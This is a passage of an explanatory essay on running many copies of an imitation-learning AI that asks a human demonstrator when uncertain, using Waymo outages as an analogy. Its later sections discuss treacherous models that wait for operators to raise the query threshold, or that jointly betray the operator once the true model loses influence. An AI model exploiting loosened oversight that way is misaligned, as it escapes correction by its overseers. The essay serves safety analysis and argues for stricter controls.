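An operator can stress-test the system by giving every copy the same unfamiliar case in a simulation and adding up the query probabilities to get the expected number of queries in the first wave. The demonstrator then answers a sample of these queries under time pressure, perhaps with her usual phone line switched off. The operator should keep her answers out of the posterior, since people may choose differently in a drill. The test also has to use the planned number of copies, because success with few copies is weak evidence of success with many, as Waymo's experience with smaller outages shows.

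Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in emergency simulations, Smart Cities Dive reported. In its comments, SFMTA asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for exercises to test them. In July 2026 the city's mayor also wanted proof that these systems can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). But a test only covers situations that somebody has thought of. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that kept encountering situations they had no scripted response for as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities.

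After the blackout, Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study described earlier, called for rules to ensure backup remote operations in catastrophic failures (Carrier Management, 2025). An operator needs 17 people to answer 100 queries within half an hour, even though the system normally keeps one person busy less than 1% of the time. The 16 reserve staff would be expensive and out of practice. They would also be different demonstrators, so their answers should not be used to train an imitator of the original one. It may be better for them to take over clients entirely, or to collect facts and put queries in order for the original demonstrator.

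Merging duplicate queries, as described earlier, is by far the easiest way to prepare. If one answer settles each question, even a surge with eight different questions is over in 40 minutes. But merging also spreads mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. If that answer had been broadcast to all the cars, it would have misled every one of them. The demonstrator has time to be careful with the first answer. If she spends 20 minutes on it and consults a colleague, every copy still gets the answer long before the 500 minutes are up.

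Broadcasting facts about the situation, as Waymo now does, differs from broadcasting an answer. News of a blackout helps an imitator only if its models make similar predictions about how the demonstrator behaves in one. If she has never worked through a blackout, the news may make those predictions diverge further, in which case the copies will ask more often. An operator who tells the copies not to ask is loosening the query rule, and that change needs its own justification.

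**Staged shutdown.** The operator can also pause copies before they reach the unfamiliar situation. If half of the 100 copies never ask, the longest wait falls by half and the total time blocked falls by about three quarters. In another letter to Markey, Zoox, which also runs robotaxis, said it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars or add staff if necessary. An operator of copies could use the sum of their query probabilities as a warning, because it rises before the backlog does.

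Stopping takes time, however, and requires a safe place. In San Francisco, the largest number of incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The company had told its cars to park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves, but cars still moving presumably had to cross more dark intersections. Some had begun returning at about 3 pm because of power cuts at Waymo's facilities. The new state rules require companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is hard to do if a car needs an answer from a person before it can leave. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to be able to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, when no answer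 comes, as Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Copies need a similar default that they can carry out without asking the demonstrator.

A pause also leaves people without a service they rely on. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping driverless cars off the road during major events can't be a permanent solution, because an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital. The operator should therefore plan the restart as carefully as the shutdown. If all 100 copies resume together, they may all meet the next unfamiliar problem at once. Restarting ten first means that at most ten can ask at once, and the demonstrator can answer them within 50 minutes. The other 90 then start with a posterior that already includes those answers.

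## Deciding whether to loosen the query threshold

An operator can shorten a long queue by raising alpha, which leaves fewer models in the top set, so the copies send fewer queries. Waymo similarly changed the rule for when its cars ask for confirmation after the blackout. The change takes a minute and needs no new staff, and the copies may work well for a long time afterwards. But a higher alpha weakens the guarantee that the true model stays in the top set.

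### The price of a higher alpha

When N copies share a posterior, the upper limit on expected queries is proportional to N^(2/3)/alpha, by the earlier forecasting formula. To keep this limit at its one-copy value, the operator has to multiply alpha by N^(2/3). This raises alpha/w, the upper limit on the chance of ever losing the true model, by the same factor.

If alpha/w is 0.1% with one copy, 1,000 copies need an alpha 100 times as high, which raises the permitted chance of losing the true model from 0.1% to 10%. With 10,000 copies the permitted chance is 46%, and with more than about 31,600 there is no guarantee. This calculation is new, and it rests on upper limits that a real system may stay well below. Losing the true model also does no harm as long as the remaining models predict what the demonstrator would do.

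The trade-off is very different in the travel agency simulation. By the rough calculation given earlier, raising alpha 100-fold reduces the evidence needed to dismiss a wrong value from 46.5 doublings to about 40, which saves only 14% of the queries. To halve the number of queries, the operator would have to raise alpha to 10⁻⁷, which would raise the limit on the chance of losing the true model from five in a billion to 5%.

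Loosening the threshold cuts queries far more in problems like Christiano's hard case, where M models have equal weight and only the true one does not predict the catastrophic action. Suppose the operator raises alpha until the top set holds one model in 100, picked at random. The imitator then sends about 1% as many queries, but the true model has a 99% chance of being outside the set when the catastrophic decision comes. A large drop in queries should therefore worry the operator, because it suggests that many low-weight models were causing the queries, and the true model may be one of them.

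If the operator raises alpha partway through a run, the proof by Cohen and colleagues still gives an upper limit on the chance of losing the true model, but that limit is now the largest alpha ever used, divided by w. So a rule that loosens the threshold only when the queue is full has no better guarantee than one that always uses the loosest setting.

In principle, the operator can sometimes raise alpha without making a later loss more likely than it was at the start. For example, if the demonstrator's answers have raised the true model's weight from one in a million to one in 10,000, alpha can also rise 100-fold. But the operator doesn't know which model is true and so can't look up its weight. The weight of the leading model is a poor substitute, because that model may be wrong about something that hasn't happened yet.

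### One large failure or many small ones

Suppose 1,000 copies run with alpha/w at 0.1%, and each copy's chance of losing the true model is as high as this limit allows. On average, one copy loses it, whether or not the copies share a posterior. If each copy has its own posterior and they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one loses the true model. If they share a posterior, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 lose it, and otherwise none do.

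A shared posterior is better if a single failure could be a catastrophe, since it makes it much less likely that any copy fails. Separate posteriors are better if the harm grows faster than the number of failed copies. For example, if one of 1,000 copies approves fraudulent refunds, it stands out from the rest and the company can absorb the loss, but if all of them do, there is no correctly behaving copy to compare them with, and the company may go bankrupt before anyone notices.

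Giving each copy its own posterior produces too many queries for one demonstrator, but the operator can divide the copies into groups that each share a posterior. With ten groups of 100, the limit on total queries is about 2.2 times the limit for one shared posterior, although the actual number of queries could be up to ten times the number with one shared posterior. The chance that at least one group loses the true model is at most 1%, and each failure affects 100 copies instead of 1,000. Grouping is more attractive after the threshold is loosened, because a failure affecting all the copies may no longer be very unlikely, as it was at the old alpha.

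### Unlikely events with many copies

The result that unlikely events stay unlikely also weakens as the operator adds copies. Let p be the probability of a bad event over T decisions if the demonstrator makes them all. Cohen and colleagues prove that with the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens and the true model never leaves the top set is at most

T² × B / (ln x − 3 × ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = T² × B/(27p).

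B is the limit on the sum of the cubed query probabilities. If N copies make t decisions each, T is N × t. With 1,000 copies, T² is a million times as large as with one, and the logarithms in the denominator grow too slowly to offset that increase.

The formula gives less than 100% only if p is below roughly e^(−Q), where Q is T^(2/3) × B^(1/3), the limit on expected queries. With the refund clerk's values, p has to be below about 10^(−6,900) for 1,000 decisions, or about 10^(−690,000) if 1,000 copies make 1,000 decisions each. No event that an operator worries about is that unlikely, so the formula has no practical use at either size.

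Raising alpha in proportion to N^(2/3) keeps Q the same, so in the formula it cancels the effect of the extra copies. But the formula leaves out every case in which the true model drops out of the top set, and raising alpha makes those cases more likely.

The bound is tighter for events that involve only one client. On any single decision, the imitator is at most (1 + the query probability) times as likely as the demonstrator to produce a given action. If a client's case takes 20 decisions with a query probability of at most 1% each, a bad outcome for that client is at most 1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22 times as likely as with the demonstrator. This assumes a fair world, clients whose cases don't affect each other, and a true model that stays in the top set. The number of copies doesn't change this bound, but it does change the bound for an event that depends on all the copies together, such as a bank run.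 With 1,000 copies making 20,000 decisions in total, the factor grows to about 10⁸⁶.

### The case for loosening when the queue is long

Keeping alpha low also does harm. With 100 copies in the main example, a client waits more than seven hours for an answer, even about which seat to choose. If a wrong seat would be less harmful than the wait, the copy should choose a seat without asking the demonstrator.

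*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument as a theorem. In the paper's setup, users send questions to a language model, at most one per round. The language model produces an answer with a confidence level, and the system either returns the answer or adds the question to a queue for human experts, who are always right. The system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it returns, each expert review, and each round a question spends in the queue.

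The best policy passes a question to the experts if the language model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

1 − M/c,

where c is the cost of a wrong answer. M is the full cost of a review, including the delay it causes for other questions. Saketos and colleagues prove that M never falls as the queue grows, so the required accuracy never rises. When the queue is full, the system has to return the answer, however unreliable it is. For an imitator, the equivalent would be an alpha that rises with the backlog.

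The accuracy of each confidence level is unknown at first and can be estimated only from the questions that the experts review. The algorithm in the paper, KL-PBD, assumes an accuracy near the low end of what the reviews so far allow and follows the best policy for that assumption. Its regret is its extra loss compared with the best policy for the true accuracies. With K confidence levels and T rounds, regret grows in proportion to K × log T if every accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, and otherwise no faster than about √(K × T). Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better.

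The tests used small language models and three sets of mathematical and medical questions. The system measured confidence by asking the model each question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed. An expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round, and the queue could hold eight questions. With the largest model on the medical questions, average regret after 100,000 questions was 100 for KL-PBD, 40 for a less cautious variant and 7,611 for an algorithm that ignored the queue. In tests with slower experts, algorithms that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time.

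Another test used simulated questions and varied the speed of the experts. The language model alone would have answered 68% of these questions correctly.

| Chance that an expert finishes a review in a round | Average accuracy required to skip review | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 77% |
| 40% | 51% | 84% |
| 60% | 66% | 91% |
| 80% | 76% | 96% |
| 100% | 88% | 99% |

When experts are slow, the system returns answers that are more likely wrong than right, which is the correct decision under the model's penalties for errors and delay. An operator who never loosened the query threshold would do worse by this measure, because questions would wait too long.

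The experiments also suggest that loosening the threshold can leave errors uncorrected. One variant of the algorithm used the average accuracy observed so far instead of a cautious estimate. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happened to be favorable, it stopped sending such questions to the experts, so no later reviews could correct the estimate. On one set of questions, its regret ranged from 11 in the best run to 10,658 in the worst. Copies with a higher alpha have the same problem because they stop asking about the cases in which only the dropped models disagreed.

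### When an error has no fixed price

The theorem assumes that every wrong answer costs the same known, finite amount. The effect of this assumption is easiest to see in the last round, where the required accuracy is

1 − (review cost + waiting cost × ((b + 1)/μ − 1))/c,

with b questions in the queue and μ the chance that an expert finishes a review in a round. This follows from Saketos and colleagues' formulas. The table uses the costs from their main experiments (0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting) and raises the cost of an error from their value of 1.

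| Cost of a wrong answer | Required accuracy, empty queue | Required accuracy, seven waiting | Required accuracy, queue full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 9% | none |
| 10 | 97% | 91% | none |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.1% | none |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 99.91% | none |

When the penalty for an error is small, a long queue justifies returning almost any answer without review. When the penalty is 1,000 times larger, the queue hardly affects the decision until it is full, and then the system returns every answer anyway. Over a long run, the experts can review at most 35% of the questions, so the system has to answer at least 65% alone, however large the penalty. On the medical questions, answers were right only 79% of the time even when all 20 attempts agreed. If no other confidence level did better, at least one answer in eight would be wrong under any policy, and the total penalty would grow without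 limit as the penalty per error rose.

This happens because questions keep arriving and the queue has a maximum length. If each of N copies stops when it asks a question, there are never more than N open queries, so the operator can make the queue long enough to hold them all, and then nothing forces a copy to act. The theorem is a good argument for loosening the threshold in a service that can't turn questions away, but a much weaker one for copies that can stop and wait safely.

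Low regret doesn't prove that a system is safe either. In one simulation, the penalty was 3 for a review and 2 for an error, so the best policy was never to request a review. KL-PBD requested none, and almost a third of its answers were wrong. Its regret was zero because the ideal policy would have made the same errors.

An error in this model also has no effect on later questions. Plaut and colleagues describe the opposite extreme in a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. They note that some definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as a success, since nothing it does from then on could improve its position. Cohen and colleagues object to any fixed maximum on how bad an outcome can be. The demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing something, and the imitator doesn't know the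 reason, so it can't supply the maximum that the theorem needs.

For many kinds of case, the operator can supply it. A wrong seat costs a small refund. The operator can give such cases a higher alpha and leave it unchanged for the rest, even if all the cases share a posterior. The chance that the true model is ever missing from the top set in a strict case is still at most the strict alpha divided by w, because the looser cases don't affect how the demonstrator's answers change the weights. (This follows from the same proof, though Cohen and colleagues do not consider several thresholds.)

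Sorting the cases correctly then matters a lot. The choice of seat is harmless for most travelers but may not be for one who needs oxygen on board. The operator should loosen the threshold for a kind of case only if a mistake would be tolerable even in the worst case of that kind.

### The case for a stricter threshold

More copies can also be a reason to lower alpha. If the harm is proportional to the number of copies that fail, it depends on N × alpha/w. Keeping this at the level for one copy would require 1,000 copies to use an alpha 1,000 times lower. The limit on total queries would then be 100,000 times as high as for a single copy, which no demonstrator could handle. But in the travel agency simulation, a 1,000-fold lower alpha would probably need only about 21% more queries. Where queries grow with the logarithm of 1/alpha, raising or lowering alpha has little effect on the number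 of queries.

Paul Christiano raised a related problem in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If an operator wants a catastrophe to be at most 1 + ε times as likely with the imitator as with the demonstrator, he expected the number of queries to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. He had in mind HCH, a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with help from copies of himself, who can consult further copies. He suggested that with N copies, ε may have to be as small as 1/N.

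Small increases in risk multiply when many copies contribute to one result. If each of 1,000 copies makes a catastrophe 1% more likely, the combined factor can be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. With a margin of 0.1% per copy, the combined factor is only about 2.7. Christiano estimates that a 0.1% margin takes at least ten times as many queries as a 1% margin.

Michael Cohen thought the method could achieve a guarantee of this form, but he had not proved it. The closest bound he had proved contained a constant of about 40 and depended on the prior weight of the true model. He was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof and not of the method. He doubted that the number of queries could grow more slowly than 1/ε, and he was "a little skeptical" that a margin larger than about 1/N would be enough. Christiano also asked how much data it would take for the courses of events under the imitator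 to be almost the same as under the demonstrator. Cohen answered that his bound on the difference does not approach zero, no matter how much data there is.

Vanessa Kosoy asked why Christiano needed such a strong bound. I think her question is fair for copies that serve separate clients, since a 1% margin for each client stays at 1% however many copies there are. The small margin is necessary when the copies work on one project and each builds on what the others have done. With a margin of 0.1% for each of 1,000 copies, all their query probabilities during the project can add up to only about one. The copies would have to learn nearly everything they need from the demonstrator before the project starts.

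The margin holds only while the true model is in the top set. Raising alpha would also reduce the query probabilities, and so appear to meet the margin even if the true model were no longer in that set.

### Models that agree until something new happens

A long period of few queries and unsurprising answers from the demonstrator is weaker evidence for loosening the threshold than it seems, even though that is when loosening is most tempting.

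Suppose two models of the refund clerk are identical except that one includes an extra rule about what she will do if a certain consumer law passes. The rule adds ten bits to the model's description, so the longer model starts with about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. Both predict the same choices until the law passes, so her answers before then can't change this ratio. Suppose also that the longer model is true. If alpha is 0.0001, both models are in the top set, and the copies will ask when the law passes. If the operator has raised alpha to 0.01, the true model is excluded, and the copies will continue as before without asking.

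Cohen and colleagues use pairs of models like these in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They also prove that a longer record doesn't remove the problem, because simple new situations never run out. The complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to driverless cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

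An operator who tested a higher alpha on old decisions would find nothing wrong. The two models had never disagreed, so every query in the record would have had the same result.

A treacherous model could exploit this. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen considered what such a model could do when alpha is low enough to keep an honest model in the top set. Any false prediction would trigger a query, so it couldn't get a harmful action through. It could slightly shift the probabilities of actions that the demonstrator might take anyway. Or it could wait, in case other treacherous models exhaust the demonstrator's patience and the operators "quietly increase alpha after the billionth query".

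Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, asked whether many deceptive models could copy the true model until it no longer had any influence, then all betray the operator at the same time. Cohen replied that this moment never comes if alpha is low enough, but comes soon if alpha is too high. Raising alpha can therefore turn a safe system into one that fails shortly afterwards, and with a shared posterior, it would fail in every copy.

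Raising alpha leaves less room for error in the estimate of w, and the operator may not notice when that room runs out. Suppose the operator estimates that w is 0.01 and sets alpha at 0.00001, for a failure chance of at most 0.1%. If w is really 0.0005, the true limit is 2%, which is worse than planned but still useful. If the operator then raises alpha 100-fold, they will believe that the limit is 10%. But alpha is now twice the true model's weight, so the true model drops out at once unless an answer has raised its weight in the meantime.

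Cohen and Hutter think an imitator is unlikely to contain deceptive programs. To wait for a better moment, such a program would have to understand that its outputs affect an outside world that continues after its own computation ends. They argue that it has no reason to believe this, because a simpler picture, in which there is nothing to influence outside the computation, explains everything it has observed. They also argue that training would gradually remove any part of a neural network that only approves another part's predictions.

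The argument about training doesn't apply to the exact query rule, where the models on the list are fixed and only their weights change. Cohen and Hutter's more relevant argument for such a list is that a program that simulates intelligent beings who choose a world to imitate should be longer than one that picks from the same set of worlds directly. Christiano disagrees about how much weight the simulated beings would get, and the question is still open. But the consumer law example doesn't depend on deception, so loosening the threshold would be risky even if Cohen and Hutter are right.

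A sensible precaution is to decide in advance that a long queue alone never justifies a higher alpha. Some models on the list may behave differently once the threshold rises, and this commitment prevents them from triggering a rise just by causing enough queries.

### Alternatives to loosening

The table compares ways to run many copies, starting from one copy with alpha/w at 0.1%, and gives query limits relative to that copy. The figures come from the same upper limits as before and assume that every demonstrator's true model has the same prior weight.

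| Arrangement | Limit on queries per demonstrator | Limit on the chance that any posterior loses the true model | Copies that one failure reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1,000 copies, same alpha | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 copies, alpha 100 times as high | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 copies, same alpha | 22 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1,000 copies, same alpha, in ten groups with a demonstrator and a posterior each | 22 | 1% | 100 |

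Running fewer copies is the simplest alternative and often reduces output very little. In the main example, a single demonstrator can keep only 12 copies at work, so an operator with 100 could switch off 80 and lose almost no output. The only drawback of adding copies more slowly, by the earlier rollout rule, is the delay.

More demonstrators help if each has their own group of copies, so that no copy imitates a mixture of people. Ten demonstrators cost ten salaries, but each failure affects only a tenth of the copies. The chance that any group fails rises only to 1%, compared with 10% if the threshold is loosened.

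Of the alternatives, only narrowing the imitator's work makes a higher alpha safe. Suppose the travel agency's imitator stops serving one of its three clients. The number of possible models of the demonstrator falls from 531,441 to 6,561, so with equal weights, the true model starts with 81 times as much weight. Alpha can then rise 81-fold while alpha/w stays the same. By the rough calculation used before, the number of queries would fall from about 420 to 240. Most of this reduction comes from serving one client fewer, and somebody else now has to serve that client. Narrowing makes most sense when one part of the work causes a large share of the queries or has the most dangerous errors.

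### A checklist for approving a change

Whoever approves a higher alpha should not be the person whose queue it would shorten. The approver should get written answers to these questions:

1. *What is alpha/w before and after the change?* The calculation should use the lowest plausible value of w. If w could be 100 times smaller than the best estimate, a stated risk of 0.1% may really be 10%, and a stated risk of 10% means that there is no guarantee.
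2. *Which kinds of case does the change cover, and what is the worst error in each?* If nobody can put a price on the worst error, the old alpha should stay for that kind of case.
3. *Do the copies contribute to a shared result?* If they do, a margin that is acceptable for one copy may be far too large for all of them together.
4. *How many queries will it save?* The operator can replay recorded decisions with the new alpha and add up the query probabilities. The result will probably be too optimistic, because the replay uses answers that the looser imitator would never have requested. If the saving is small, the change isn't worth the risk. If it is large, the operator should find out which models were causing the queries.
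5. *Where do the dropped models differ from the ones that remain?* Old decisions can't show this if the models have always agreed. The operator should look for invented cases in which they disagree, such as a new law or a power cut, and ask the demonstrator what she would do. If her answers match a dropped model, the operator should reject the change.
6. *What would it cost to run fewer copies, wait, narrow the work or hire another demonstrator?* The answer should be in money or hours, so that the approver can compare it with the added risk.
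7. *How will the operator find out about errors?* The system can still calculate which decisions the old alpha would have sent to the demonstrator, and send her a random 5% of them. These extra queries don't weaken the guarantee, and they keep some answers coming about the cases where the copies now act alone.
8. *When does the change expire, and who can reverse it sooner?* The system should keep the weights of all the models, including those outside the top set. Lowering alpha then brings back every model that still has enough weight, but it can't undo what the copies did in the meantime. A trial should therefore start with a few copies and end on a fixed date unless the approver renews it.
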